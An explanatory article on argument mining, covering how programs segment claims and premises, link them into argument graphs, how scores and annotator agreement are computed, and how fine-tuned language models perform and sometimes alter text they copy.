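# Argument mining and its use to detect unsupported claims in human and machine-written text

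## What is argument mining, and what does it mean for a claim to be unsupported?

Argument mining is the automatic identification of arguments in text. Given an essay, a court judgment or a web comment, an argument mining program returns the writer's claims, the premises offered for them, and which of these statements support or attack each other. The field draws on natural language processing, which builds programs that handle human language, and on argumentation theory, the study of how people give reasons. In their widely used survey *Argument Mining*, Lawrence and Reed (2019) contrast it with opinion mining, which identifies what people think of a product or a policy but not why.

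People can do this work by hand, but it is slow. Lawrence and Reed cite Robert Horn and his team, whose maps of the debate over whether computers can think took more than 7,000 hours. A program that recovers arguments at scale could also show where an argument is missing, so researchers have used argument mining to look for unsupported claims, first in human writing and later in the output of language models (neural networks trained to predict text). However, a claim can be unsupported in three different ways, and argument mining by itself is well suited to finding only one of them.

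### From a sentence to a graph

A *claim* is a statement that a writer asks readers to accept. In the sentence "The city should replace the bridge because it is no longer safe: inspectors found cracks in two piers," the claim is that the city should replace the bridge. A *premise*, which some datasets call evidence, is a statement offered as a reason for a claim or for another premise. Claims and premises are both *argument components*, stretches of text that play a part in an argument.

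A program needs four steps to get from the sentence to its structure. First, it separates the components from the surrounding text and marks where each begins and ends, often by tagging the words one after another. This sentence has three components, and the word "because" is a useful clue but isn't part of any of them. Second, the program labels each component as a claim or a premise. Third, it decides which components are related. Three components make six ordered pairs, but only two are real links. Fourth, it labels each link as support or attack.

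The result is an *argument graph*, a diagram whose nodes are components and whose arrows are relations. One support arrow runs from "inspectors found cracks in two piers" to "it is no longer safe", and a second runs from "it is no longer safe" to "the city should replace the bridge". The cracks support the claim only indirectly, through the statement about safety.

Researchers agree on the four steps but name them differently. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 46 tasks for testing language models on argumentation, uses "relation identification" to mean telling support from attack. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) uses the same phrase to mean deciding whether a link exists at all. Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla (2026) complain in *Designing and Analysing Argument Mining Pipelines* that tasks differ in name and function from one system to the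 next, which makes the systems hard to compare. Some recent programs produce the whole graph in one pass instead of following the steps in sequence.

Researchers also disagree about which step is hardest. *From Argument Components to Graphs* describes the two relational steps as inherently harder than labelling components, while *Compact Prompting in Instruction-tuned LLMs for Joint Argumentative Component Detection* (2026) treats relation classification as already handled fairly well and finding components in raw text as the neglected problem. They may disagree partly because they have different relational steps in mind. In *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, Stab and Gurevych (2016) had three people independently mark the arguments in 80 student essays. The annotators often disagreed about whether two statements were connected, but rarely confused support with attack.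 Where one saw a support relation, another saw no link about 39% of the time and an attack less than 1% of the time.

Argument graphs have a few basic shapes. The bridge argument is *serial*, meaning that its statements form a chain. If the writer had added that the bridge is too narrow for buses, the argument would also be *convergent*, because two premises would support the claim independently. In a *linked* argument, the premises support the claim only together, as in "The law obliges the city to replace unsafe bridges, and this bridge is unsafe." A *divergent* argument uses one premise for several claims. For example, the cracks might also be a reason to inspect the city's other bridges. Theorists still dispute how to tell linked from convergent arguments in ordinary prose, and Stab and Gurevych left that distinction to later analysis.

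An attack can target a claim itself or the step from the evidence to the claim. "A repair would be just as safe and far cheaper" is a *rebutting* attack, a reason to think the claim is wrong. Someone who objects that "the cracks are only in the surface coating" is making an *undercutting* attack, because they accept that the inspectors found cracks but deny that the cracks make the bridge unsafe. The philosopher John Pollock drew this distinction, but many datasets label both kinds "attack".

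The middle statement of the bridge argument, "It is no longer safe", is hard to classify because it supports replacing the bridge and is itself supported by the cracks. Some theorists call such a statement both a claim and a premise, some call it a subclaim, and some reserve "claim" for the final conclusion. Under the guidelines of *Swiss4Arg* (2026), a dataset in the Swiss national languages, replacement would be the "major claim", the lack of safety a "claim" and the cracks a "premise". In Stab and Gurevych's scheme, the labels depend on the essay. If the bridge argument made up one paragraph of an essay on public spending, replacing the bridge would be the claim and the other two statements would be premises. What a program labels as a claim therefore depends largely on the dataset it was trained on.

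### Toulmin's six roles and Freeman's simpler scheme

In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed six roles for the parts of an argument, because he thought premises and a conclusion were too coarse a description of how people argue. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) still uses his model, in a system where a person and a language model edit the same argument graph. The philosopher James Freeman reworked the model in 1991 and again in 2011, mostly by reducing it. The table applies both schemes to the step from the cracks to the bridge's safety.

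| Toulmin's role | Function | In the bridge example | In Freeman's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The statement at stake | The bridge is no longer safe | Conclusion |
| Grounds (or data) | The facts offered for it | Inspectors found cracks in two piers | Premise |
| Warrant | The rule that makes the facts count | Cracked piers may give way under load | Another premise, linked to the first |
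| Backing | Support for the rule | Engineering studies of bridge failures | A premise for that premise |
| Qualifier | The strength of the claim | "Probably" | A property of the step from premises to conclusion |
| Rebuttal | The condition under which the claim fails | Unless the cracks are only in the coating | Kept, as an attack on the conclusion or on the step |

Only the first two rows come from the sentence. The reader has to supply the other four, which is the main practical problem with Toulmin's model. According to Freeman, the roles fit a live exchange, where a challenger asks "How do you get from cracks to danger?" and the speaker answers with a warrant. In a finished text nobody has asked, so the warrant is usually unstated, and when it does appear it is hard to tell from the grounds. *Automatic recognition of argumentation structure in short monological texts* (Peldszus, 2017)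 reviews a further criticism, that the model is flat, meaning it describes one step at a time. The move from "no longer safe" to "replace the bridge" therefore needs a second diagram with a second warrant, perhaps that a city should replace any bridge it cannot keep safe. Freeman's premises and conclusions can be chained together without an extra diagram or warrant.

Most datasets simplify further than Freeman and keep only claims, premises, support and attack. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) describes this core as mostly consistent across the literature, though the exact labels vary. Lopes Cardoso, Sousa-Silva and colleagues explain in *Argumentation models and their use in corpus annotation* (2023) that simpler schemes are preferred because richer ones need longer guidelines and more expert annotators (the people who label the texts), and annotators tend to agree less when there are more labels.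 When Habernal and Gurevych applied Toulmin's model to web comments, blogs and forum posts for *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016), they dropped the warrant, and also the qualifier because the data contained none.

The standard graph leaves out warrants, the rules that connect reasons to claims. This simplification is reasonable, but it makes unsupported claims harder to detect, because a bad reason goes wrong in its warrant. Language models may make it more practical to include warrants, since they can write out an unstated one on request, as they do in *GroundWork*. But the result is a reconstruction, and the writer may have had a different rule in mind.

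### Origins of the field

The first experiments relied heavily on legal texts. Researchers at Dundee had assembled the Araucaria corpus, a collection of editorials, parliamentary records, court summaries and online discussions with their arguments marked by hand. In 2007 the group announced joint work on automatic analysis with a team at Leuven, in a notice titled *Harnessing the Araucaria Corpus*. This work led to *Automatic Detection of Arguments in Legal Texts*, in which Moens, Boiy and colleagues trained a program on labelled examples to tell argument from other text. The program classified about 74% of sentences correctly across several kinds of document. Mochales Palau and Moens (2009) then recovered whole structures, using a hand-written grammar that arranged the parts of a legal argument into a tree. Court decisions suited this method because judges reason in set patterns and signal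 their steps with explicit connecting words. The grammar relied on those words and missed any relation not marked by one.

During the 2010s the field moved beyond the courts. The *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Argumentation Mining* (2014) contain studies of vaccine-injury cases, genetics articles, nineteenth-century philosophy and student essays, along with a paper by Joonsuk Park and Claire Cardie on what kind of support statements in online comments need. The workshop met every year after that and drew a record 41 submissions in 2019. Larger datasets followed, including Stab and Gurevych's 402 essays with 6,089 argument components. More recently, researchers have turned from chains of separately trained classifiers to general language models that follow written instructions, as Li, Schlegel and colleagues recount in *Large Language Models in Argument Mining* (2025).

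### Three ways for a claim to be unsupported

If the example is shortened to "The city should replace the bridge," it becomes a *claim without a stated reason*, because the text offers no premise for it. In the graph, no support arrow points to the claim's node, so a program that has built the graph correctly can find it without any information about bridges. This works only if the method allows unlinked claims. Stab and Gurevych noted that an earlier approach did not, because it joined every component into a single tree.

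A missing premise is not always a fault. Every chain of reasons stops somewhere, and even in the original sentence, "inspectors found cracks in two piers" has no premise of its own. Writers also leave out premises they consider obvious, and logicians call an argument with a part missing an *enthymeme*. Lawrence and Reed observe that a writer may equally omit a premise to hide an argument's weakness. A check that looks only at end points will pass "The city should replace the bridge because it is no longer safe", even though the alarming statement about safety has no support, because the claim itself has a reason.

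With different evidence, the argument might read, "The city should replace the bridge because it is no longer safe: the paint is peeling on two piers." The graph has the same three nodes and two arrows as before. The paint may well be peeling, but that does not show that the bridge is unsafe. This is a *claim with an insufficient reason*, one whose stated premise, even if true, does not justify it. The faulty step is the warrant, the assumption that peeling paint makes a bridge dangerous, which appears in neither the text nor the graph.

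"Support" can mean offering a reason for a claim or successfully justifying it. The guidelines of *Swiss4Arg* apply the label "supports" to a statement that "reinforces, justifies, or provides evidence for its target", which doesn't separate the two meanings. In practice, a support arrow usually shows only that a reason was offered. Judging whether that reason justifies the claim is a separate task with its own datasets. Programs attempt it by learning from human judgments, or by writing out the warrant (the assumption that connects the reason to the claim) and testing it.

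The original sentence, unchanged, can also illustrate the remaining fault. Suppose that a language model wrote it when asked to summarise an inspection report that mentions rusty railings but no cracks. The claim has a reason, and cracked piers would be a good one. But the statement about the inspectors is a *claim not backed by the source*, meaning that the reference documents do not support it, whatever reasons the text gives. In machine-written text this is a form of *hallucination*, generated content that is false or not backed by the source it should be based on. Human writers do the same when they misreport a document.

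A checker cannot find this fault by reading the sentence alone. The checker needs to compare it with the report, using a test such as *entailment*, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another text true. A statement that fails the test may still be true, since the piers could have cracks that the inspectors missed. The graph shows that the whole case for replacement depends on the statement about cracks, so that statement is the one to check first.

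The faults can occur together or separately. A summary may be faithful to its source and still contain a poor argument, because the source did. A claim given without reasons may also match the source word for word.

### How to read the scores

Suppose that a document contains 10 claims, and that a program marks 8 stretches of text as claims, 6 of them rightly. Its *precision*, the share of marked items that are right, is 6/8, or 0.75. Its *recall*, the share of real claims that it found, is 6/10, or 0.60. *F1* combines the two in a way that punishes imbalance:

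F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

Modest errors in argument mining can cause large errors in detecting unsupported claims. Suppose 90 of 100 claims have exactly one premise each and the other 10 have none. A program that finds 80% of the premises and makes no other mistakes will miss 18. It will then report 28 claims as having no premise when only 10 have none, a precision of 0.36.

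*Macro F1* is the average of the F1 scores for all labels, weighted equally, so a program that ignores rare labels scores poorly. If 95 relations out of 100 are support and 5 are attack, a program that labels every relation "support" is right 95% of the time. Its F1 is about 0.97 for support but 0 for attack, so its macro F1 is only 0.49. Scoring details vary between studies. Ajjour and colleagues count a stretch of text as found only if its boundaries match exactly, so a boundary that is off by one word counts the same as missing the component. Lawrence and Reed use "macro-average" to mean an average over datasets, not labels.

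All these scores compare the program with labels that people assigned, and people disagree. *Annotator agreement* measures how far they give the same labels independently, corrected for the agreement that chance would produce. The usual statistic is kappa (κ):

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of the same 100 sentences as claims, and 5 of their choices match. They agree on 90% of the sentences, the 5 they both marked and the 85 neither marked. But if each had marked 10 sentences at random, they would agree on 82% on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A common reading, which Lawrence and Reed cite, treats values from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate agreement and from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

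Stab and Gurevych's results show why the correction for chance matters. Their annotators agreed on whether a claim was present in 88.9% of sentences, but κ was 0.635. For attack relations, they agreed on 99.6% of pairs, but κ was 0.737, because attacks made up under 1% of the possible pairs and chance alone would have produced agreement of about 98%. Of the argument components, the annotators agreed least on claims. When one annotator marked a sentence as containing a claim, another marked a premise there 31% of the time.

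Agreement between annotators also depends on genre. Stab and Gurevych list a κ of 0.83 for short German texts written to order, each with a single argument of at most five components, and 0.43 for the introductions and discussions of scientific articles. Trained readers of the articles often could not agree on the structure that a program is supposed to recover, so a program's low score against their labels is partly due to the unreliability of the labels.

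## How does a program find claims and premises in raw text?

The first step, finding where each argument component begins and ends, is *segmentation*. The usual method turns it into a decision about every word. The program tags a word B if it begins a component, I if it is inside one and O if it is outside. Counting punctuation marks as words, the correct tags for the bridge sentence are:

The/B city/I should/I replace/I the/I bridge/I because/O it/B is/I no/I longer/I safe/I :/O inspectors/B found/I cracks/I in/I two/I piers/I ./O

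Each B marks the start of a component, which runs until the next O or B. I and O tags alone would be enough for this sentence, because an O separates each component from the next, but in other sentences components are adjacent. In "Because the bridge is unsafe the city should replace it", the premise ends at "unsafe" and the claim starts at the next word. Without a B on that word, the program would merge the premise and claim into one component.

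Sentence boundaries are a poor substitute for word-level tags. Stab and Gurevych tried a rule that treats every sentence of an essay as a component, except the first two and the last. The rule separated argument from other text fairly well, with an F1 of 0.867 for the I tag. It was much worse at finding where components start, with an F1 of 0.364 for the B tag, because many start partway through a sentence.

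The program can label the components as claims or premises in a second pass, or it can segment and label at once with five tags: B-Claim, I-Claim, B-Premise, I-Premise and O. With five tags, "The" would get B-Claim in Stab and Gurevych's scheme, and both "it" and "inspectors" would get B-Premise. Three-tag and five-tag scores are not comparable, since only the five-tag score counts confusing a claim with a premise as an error.

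The same statement can be a claim in one text and a premise in another, so its own words often aren't enough to determine its label. Labelling programs therefore also use the words just before it, such as "because", and its position in the text.

### From hand-built features to BERT

Stab and Gurevych segmented their essays with a *conditional random field*, a statistical model that chooses the most probable sequence of tags for a whole text. The model uses *features* they designed by hand, including a word's position in the sentence and the essay, its part of speech, and whether it is next to punctuation. Another feature is how often the preceding one to three words come right before a component in the training essays, so a phrase like "I believe that" can make a B tag more likely for the next word.

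On the 80 test essays, this model reached a macro F1 of 0.867. The annotators, scored against each other in the same way, averaged 0.886. The model's most common mistake was to extend components too far, tagging 1,548 of the 9,403 words outside components as inside. Many of these words were in concluding remarks or in long introductory phrases such as "In addition to the reasons mentioned above".

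To assign the labels, Stab and Gurevych trained a *support vector machine*, a classifier that learns from examples how to separate categories. Its features included cue words such as "therefore" and "because", first-person pronouns and the component's position. It scored 0.794 on components that people had already marked. A simple rule that labels the first component of each body paragraph as the claim and the rest as premises, with similar defaults for introductions and conclusions, scored 0.759. The difference was not statistically significant. For claims alone, the rule scored slightly higher, at 0.620 against 0.611. The rule suits essays because 62% of their body paragraphs open with a claim. When the researchers optimised the labels together with the links between components, the F1 for claims rose to 0.682, compared with 0.754 for annotators scored against each other.

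Around 2017, researchers began replacing hand-built features with *recurrent neural networks*, which read a text word by word, keep a running memory of it, and learn which clues matter. Google released a network called BERT in 2018, and many similar networks followed. These networks are trained first on large amounts of ordinary text and then on labelled arguments. They represent each word based on the words on both sides of it, and a small classifier uses these representations to assign the tags.

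By 2020, such systems could segment familiar kinds of text well. *Argument Component Segmentation with Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Caputo, Greco and La Cava, 2026) lists a score of 0.901 on the essays for a 2019 system by Georgios Petasis, and 0.870 to 0.910 on abstracts of medical trials for a BERT-type system by Mayer, Cabrio and Villata. Newer methods therefore had little room for improvement on these collections.

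### Copying the text and inserting tags

A BERT-type model gives one output for each word it reads, so each tag belongs to a specific word. The language models that have since replaced it in much of the field generate new text instead. Researchers can train one of these models to segment a document by reproducing it with tags inserted.

Caputo and colleagues did this with numbered pairs of tags. If START and END stand for the tags, the correct output for the bridge sentence is:

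START-0 The city should replace the bridge END-0 because START-1 it is no longer safe END-1 : START-2 inspectors found cracks in two piers END-2 .

An earlier method used a single separator between segments, which assigns every word to some component. With paired tags, "because" can stay outside.

The team *fine-tuned* three open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Mistral v0.3 (7 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), which means they trained the existing models further on examples of one task. To save memory, they compressed the original weights and trained only a small set of added ones, so a single consumer graphics card was enough. Each example contained an instruction, a text and the correctly tagged version of that text. The instruction prohibited adding, removing, altering or reordering words.

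Training minimises this loss:

L(θ) = − Σᵢ Σₜ log P_θ(Yᵢ,ₜ | Yᵢ,<ₜ, Iᵢ, Cᵢ)

θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and Yᵢ,ₜ is the token (a word or piece of a word) at position t in the correct tagged version of document i. Yᵢ,<ₜ is the part of that version before position t, Iᵢ is the instruction, and Cᵢ is the original text. The formula adds up a penalty for every token, and the penalty is large when the model gave the correct token a low probability. After "bridge", for example, the correct next token belongs to a closing tag. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11, but if it gives 0.1, the penalty is 2.30.

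Most of the tokens are copied from the source, so the model learns both to copy and to place tags from the same loss. Training makes altered words less likely, but the method doesn't prevent the model from changing a word when it processes a new text.

The team trained on 322 of Stab and Gurevych's 402 essays and tested on the other 80. The medical texts came from a collection of 659 abstracts of randomised controlled trials. The team trained on 350 abstracts about tumours and tested on three sets of 100, one about tumours, one about glaucoma and one about mixed conditions.

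### How Caputo and colleagues scored the output

A generative model may produce more or fewer components than the annotators marked, and then the numbers on the tags no longer correspond. Caputo and colleagues therefore paired each predicted component x with the human-marked component y that shares the most words with it, as measured by

overlap = |x ∩ y| / min(|x|, |y|)

where |x| is the number of words in x and |x ∩ y| the number of words the two share. For each pair, precision is the shared words divided by the length of x, and recall is the shared words divided by the length of y. The final precision and recall are averages over the matched pairs.

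As a result, a program can score well even when it misses whole components. Suppose that it finds "The city should replace the bridge" and "because it is no longer safe", but misses the component about the cracks. The first component is an exact match. The second contains one word too many, so its precision is 5/6 and its recall is 1. The averages are 0.92 for precision and 1 for recall, which gives an F1 of 0.96, although the program missed one component in three. Missing the cracks would also make the statement about safety look unsupported. The overlap scores, which were between 0.87 and 0.92 for all models and test sets, measure how well the matched components fit, but not how many components the models missed.

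The team also converted the output to B, I and O tags and scored those, and missed components do lower this score. The best results were 0.910 on the essays (Mistral), 0.914 on the glaucoma abstracts, 0.912 on the tumour abstracts and 0.906 on the mixed abstracts. Llama scored only 0.710 on the essays, but 0.857 when the team ignored the difference between B and I, so much of its error was in marking where components start. The number of components was about right on average. Mistral found 14.5 per essay, the same as the annotators, and its counts for individual essays correlated with theirs at 0.94. The correlation was only 0.71 on the tumour abstracts, where the program more often found too many or too few components.

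Fine-tuning made most of the difference. The same models scored between 0.17 and 0.28 on the essays when given only an instruction, and between 0.34 and 0.42 when the prompt also included a few worked examples. These models are small, so their results are weak evidence of what the strongest models of 2026 could do with a prompt alone. *Contemporary LLMs struggle with extracting formal legal arguments* (Held and Habernal, 2025) tested general-purpose models on legal texts and found what its title states. Evaluations of larger models often skip segmentation, the step of finding where arguments begin and end. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), for instance, covers models up to GPT-5.2 but tests them only on classifying arguments.

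Caputo and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to label components. The model reads the whole text with its numbered components and returns a list of labels, which for essays are major claim, claim and premise. The team compared the labels it gave to human-marked components with those it gave to automatically segmented ones:

| Model | Essays, human segments | Essays, automatic segments | Glaucoma abstracts, human segments | Glaucoma abstracts, automatic segments |
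|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.879 | 0.835 | 0.926 | 0.921 |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 0.867 | 0.801 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.855 | 0.809 | 0.936 | 0.928 |

Automatic segmentation barely lowered scores on the abstracts. On the essays it lowered them by between 0.044 and 0.066, which is hard to reconcile with the team's conclusion that there was "no drop in performance". These drops are still clearly smaller than those of an earlier system by Morio and colleagues, which lost 0.130 on the essays and 0.226 on the glaucoma abstracts. The comparison probably makes automatic segmentation look somewhat better than it is, because a component that the program missed has no predicted label to score.

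### Does the program match human annotators?

Caputo and colleagues compared their models' segmentation only with the reference labels. They did not measure how well one expert's segmentation agrees with another's, so their results can't establish their claim that the models' segmentation is comparable to that of human experts.

On the essays, Mistral's score of 0.910 is higher than the human score of 0.886 from Stab and Gurevych, but the two numbers measure different things. For the human score, three people worked independently from written guidelines, and each was scored against the others. Mistral was scored against the final labels, which the same three people settled in discussion. An individual annotator would probably also agree better with those labels than with another annotator's first attempt.

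The program had another advantage because the expert annotator who labelled all 322 training essays also took part in the discussions about the test essays. A model trained on the expert's labels can pick up the expert's habits, such as how many introductory words to leave out of a component or when to split a sentence. Stab and Gurevych report that one of their annotators often left sentences whole where the others found two components. A model trained on that annotator's labels would have learned to do the same and scored worse on the final labels, even if it was just as good at identifying arguments.

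The training and test texts also came from the same collections. The essays are all short opinion pieces from one web forum, and the abstracts all report clinical trials. Testing on abstracts about a different disease did not lower scores, but testing on a different genre did. A Mistral model trained only on the abstracts scored 0.214 on the essays. The results therefore support a narrower claim than the team's, that a small language model trained on a few hundred labelled documents of one kind can reproduce the annotators' segmentation of similar documents about as consistently as another annotator would.

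### Segmenting and labelling in one pass

The same copying method can also label the components if the tags are "claim" and "premise". Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them*, fine-tuned models on a short instruction to tag all components, with one tag for central assertions and another for supporting or attacking evidence. The researchers argue that finding and labelling components in a single pass keeps segmentation errors from spreading to a separate labelling step.

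They used three collections: the essays, transcripts of US presidential debates from 1960 to 2016, and the web texts that Habernal and Gurevych had annotated. The first three columns of the table show results for models trained and tested on the same kind of text. The last column shows results for models trained on all three collections together. The scores are macro F1 over five tags.

| Model | Essays | Debates | Web texts | All three |
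|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.893 | 0.709 | 0.562 | 0.767 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 0.842 | 0.748 | 0.479 | 0.768 |
| OPT (6.7 billion) | 0.823 | 0.760 | 0.463 | 0.782 |
| DeBERTa, a BERT-type model | 0.709 | 0.473 | 0.321 | 0.491 |

*Compact Prompting in Instruction-tuned LLMs for Joint Argumentative Component Detection*, an earlier version of this work, reported 0.878 for Llama 3 on the essays. The newer figure of 0.893 is an average over five training runs. Llama 3 found premises more reliably than claims in both versions. In the newer one, its F1 was 0.910 for the first word of a premise and 0.851 for the first word of a claim.

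Debates and web texts are much harder than essays, even for models trained on them. Speakers in debates interrupt each other and often leave the structure of an argument implicit. The web texts are informal and contain only 733 components, which is very little training data.

The generative models' lead over the BERT-type models is less convincing than it looks. In the earlier version, the BERT-type models processed at most 64 tokens at a time, while the generative models could process up to 1,024. An average essay has 366. DeBERTa's essay score barely changed between the versions. BERT-type systems' strong results on the medical abstracts also suggest that generation is not inherently better than tagging.

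Elguendouze and colleagues compare the 0.893 with Stab and Gurevych's human figure of 0.886, though they caution against reading it as "better than human annotators". The comparison is looser than they acknowledge, because the human figure is for three tags, not five, and comes from 80 essays, while the new study tested on about 40, a tenth of the collection. Prompting without fine-tuning again did badly, with scores mostly below 0.23. The team deliberately left out larger commercial models such as GPT-5.5, so the strongest systems remain untested here too.

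### When the program changes the text

A tagging program such as BERT can put a boundary in the wrong place, but it cannot change the writer's words as a generative program can. Elguendouze and colleagues found one output in which "what we do best" had become "what we did best" and "a couple of years" had become "a few years". In another, a woman who had been "doing this for 30 years" was now "doing this job". Some changes affect the argument, as when a passage on schooling called for the "least restrictive environment possible" and the model wrote "less restrictive".

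Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, describe how models tend to "fix" a text as they copy it, correcting typos, capital letters and even false statements. This is a problem with student essays, and a worse one when the purpose is to find unsupported claims, because a later check may test a statement the writer never made. If the program wrote that inspectors found cracks in "the piers" instead of "two piers", the claim could fail a comparison with the inspection report through no fault of the writer.

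How often this happens depends on the model. On the essays, GPT-2 XL reproduced 99.77% of tokens exactly, OPT 99.11% and Llama 3 only 92.10%. Even GPT-2 XL's rate would mean nearly one altered token per average essay if the errors were evenly spread. Most of Llama 3's errors were breakdowns such as malformed tags and endless loops, and only a small part were substituted or misspelled words. Elguendouze and colleagues traced the breakdowns partly to their generation settings. For example, a setting that discouraged repeated word sequences sometimes triggered loops. Caputo and colleagues call such errors rare and negligible in their own study but give no rate.

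Altered text also distorts the scores. Under the "strict" scoring behind the table above, the evaluators compare output and source token by token. When the two stop matching, they exclude the misaligned token and those after it. This can raise a program's score, because it leaves out the passages where generation went wrong. When the team realigned the texts after each alteration and scored the rest as well, Llama 3 fell from 0.893 to 0.845. GPT-2 XL, which rarely altered anything, stayed at 0.841. Most of Llama 3's large lead on the essays therefore came from the scoring method, and 0.845 is the better estimate of its accuracy.

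Strict scoring can also understate a program's accuracy, since it counts as an error any component that the annotators did not mark. The annotators marked nothing in the passage on schooling, but the OPT model marked "I believe that every child deserves equal access to education" and what follows as a claim, which seems reasonable. It also wrongly marked "As a former educator," as a claim in its own right. Elguendouze and colleagues suggest that models may help find gaps in the annotation. That is plausible, but they chose their examples by hand and did not count how many of the supposed errors were reasonable. A fair test would have people judge the extra components without knowing whether a person or a program had marked them.

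### Preventing altered text

Instead of copying the text, a program could give the positions of a component's first and last characters, but models count badly. In tests by Semin and colleagues on marking grammatical errors, the strongest model scored 52.9 out of 100 with inserted tags and 9.4 with character positions. The program could also quote only the components, but it might misquote them or quote words that occur twice in the text. Inserting tags was the most reliable method across their four tasks.

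Another solution is to keep the tags and make miscopying impossible. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, Štulc and Drchal (2026) added a filter that blocks every token except those that continue the source text or form a valid tag. After "found cracks in", the model could write "two" or close the component, but not write "the". Without the filter, 34.6% of outputs differed from the source. With it, 56 of 255,312 outputs failed, all because the model never finished its reasoning or its answer. The filter had no measurable effect on speed. Štulc and Drchal used models without fine-tuning them, on tasks such as finding names and translation errors. None of these studies tested the filter on argument mining, although Elguendouze and colleagues propose something very similar.

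The filter guarantees the wording, but the model can still choose the wrong components. In Štulc and Drchal's tests, models that copied the whole text missed fewer correct passages than models that listed them, but they also marked more passages wrongly. If argument mining behaves the same way, a program that copies the whole text would overlook fewer premises, so it would flag fewer supported claims as unsupported. But it would also mislabel more passages as premises, which can make an unsupported claim look supported.

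The filter also needs the model's token probabilities, which a chat service that returns only text does not provide. With such a service, a program has to align the output with the source afterwards and restore the writer's words. Semin and colleagues warn that this approximate matching can introduce its own errors.

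## How does a program decide which statement supports which?

Once a program has found the components, it has to work out how they are connected. It usually checks, for every ordered pair of components, whether the first supports or attacks the second. Order matters because inspectors finding cracks is a reason to think that a bridge is unsafe, but not the reverse. With n components there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs. The bridge sentence has 3 components and 6 pairs, while an average student essay has 15 components and 210 pairs.

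Few of these pairs are linked. In the student essays, each premise supports or attacks exactly one statement, so there are as many links as premises, while the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. In *Parsing Argumentation Structures*, Stab and Gurevych considered only pairs within the same paragraph, which removes most of the pairs that have no chance of being linked. Even so, 4,113 of the 4,922 pairs in their 80 test essays were unlinked. A program that called every pair unlinked would be right 84% of the time but would find no links.

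Their classifier, a support vector machine, used clues such as the number of components between the two statements, which comes first, whether they share a noun, and which cue words appear in or between them. Given components that people had already marked, it identified linked pairs with an F1 of 0.508. A rule that links every component in a body paragraph to the first one scored 0.499, and annotators scored against each other averaged 0.755.

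### Choosing the best tree

When a program judges each pair separately, its decisions can contradict each other. Let C stand for "the city should replace the bridge", P1 for "it is no longer safe" and P2 for "inspectors found cracks in two piers". Suppose that a program gives the six possible links these scores:

| From | To C | To P1 | To P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | – | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| P1 | 0.7 | – | 0.3 |
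| P2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | – |

If the program accepts every link that scores 0.5 or more, it keeps P1 → C, P2 → P1 and C → P1. The first and last of these make the argument circular, because the statements that the bridge is unsafe and that the city should replace it are each used to support the other. A higher threshold would remove this cycle but would also lose correct links elsewhere.

Stab and Gurevych instead chose all the links in a paragraph together. They used *integer linear programming*, a method for finding the set of whole-number choices (here, yes or no for each link) with the highest total under fixed rules. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the program accepts the link from component i to component j, and 0 if it does not, and let wᵢⱼ be the weight of that link. The program maximises

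Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

under three rules:

Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every i

Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ n − 1

xᵢᵢ = 0 for every i

The first rule allows each component at most one outgoing link. The second requires at least one component to have no outgoing link, and that component becomes the claim at the root of the tree. The third stops a component from supporting itself.

These rules would still allow P1 → C together with C → P1. To exclude cycles, the researchers added variables bᵢⱼ, which equal 1 if any path of links leads from i to j:

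xᵢⱼ ≤ bᵢⱼ

bᵢⱼ + bⱼₖ − bᵢₖ ≤ 1

bᵢᵢ = 0

By the first line, a link counts as a path. By the second, a path from i to j and another from j to k make a path from i to k. If the program accepted both P1 → C and C → P1, there would be a path from P1 back to itself, which the third line forbids. (The published article prints the second line in a form that no solution could satisfy. The version here follows the article's explanation in words.)

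Three components can form nine trees. P2 → P1 → C has the highest total, 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, and the next highest is 1.1. The program drops the link C → P1 even though that link's score reached the threshold.

A tree cannot represent a divergent argument, in which one premise supports several claims. Stab and Gurevych thought this acceptable for student essays, whose writers usually pick a claim first and then collect reasons for it. The only figure they found on how common divergent arguments are was about 5% of arguments, in a study of political speeches.

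### How the tree can hide an unsupported claim

When all the weights are positive, as in the table, every extra link raises the total, so the program will always link every component. That would be a serious error in the essays, where 23% of paragraphs contain at least one unlinked component.

Stab and Gurevych's own weights can be negative. They combine three kinds of information:

wᵢⱼ = ½ rᵢⱼ + ¼ (csⱼ − csᵢ) + ¼ cᵢⱼ

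Here rᵢⱼ is 1 if the classifier accepted the link, and cᵢⱼ is 1 if the labelling program called the target j a claim. The "claim score" cs is higher for components with many incoming links and few outgoing ones:

csᵢ = (inᵢ − outᵢ + n − 1) / (rel + n − 1)

where inᵢ and outᵢ count the accepted links into and out of component i, and rel counts all accepted links in the paragraph. Suppose that the classifier accepted the three links that scored 0.5 or more, and that the labelling program called only C a claim. The weights are then 0.70 for P1 → C, 0.60 for P2 → P1 and 0.55 for C → P1, and the best tree is the same as before.

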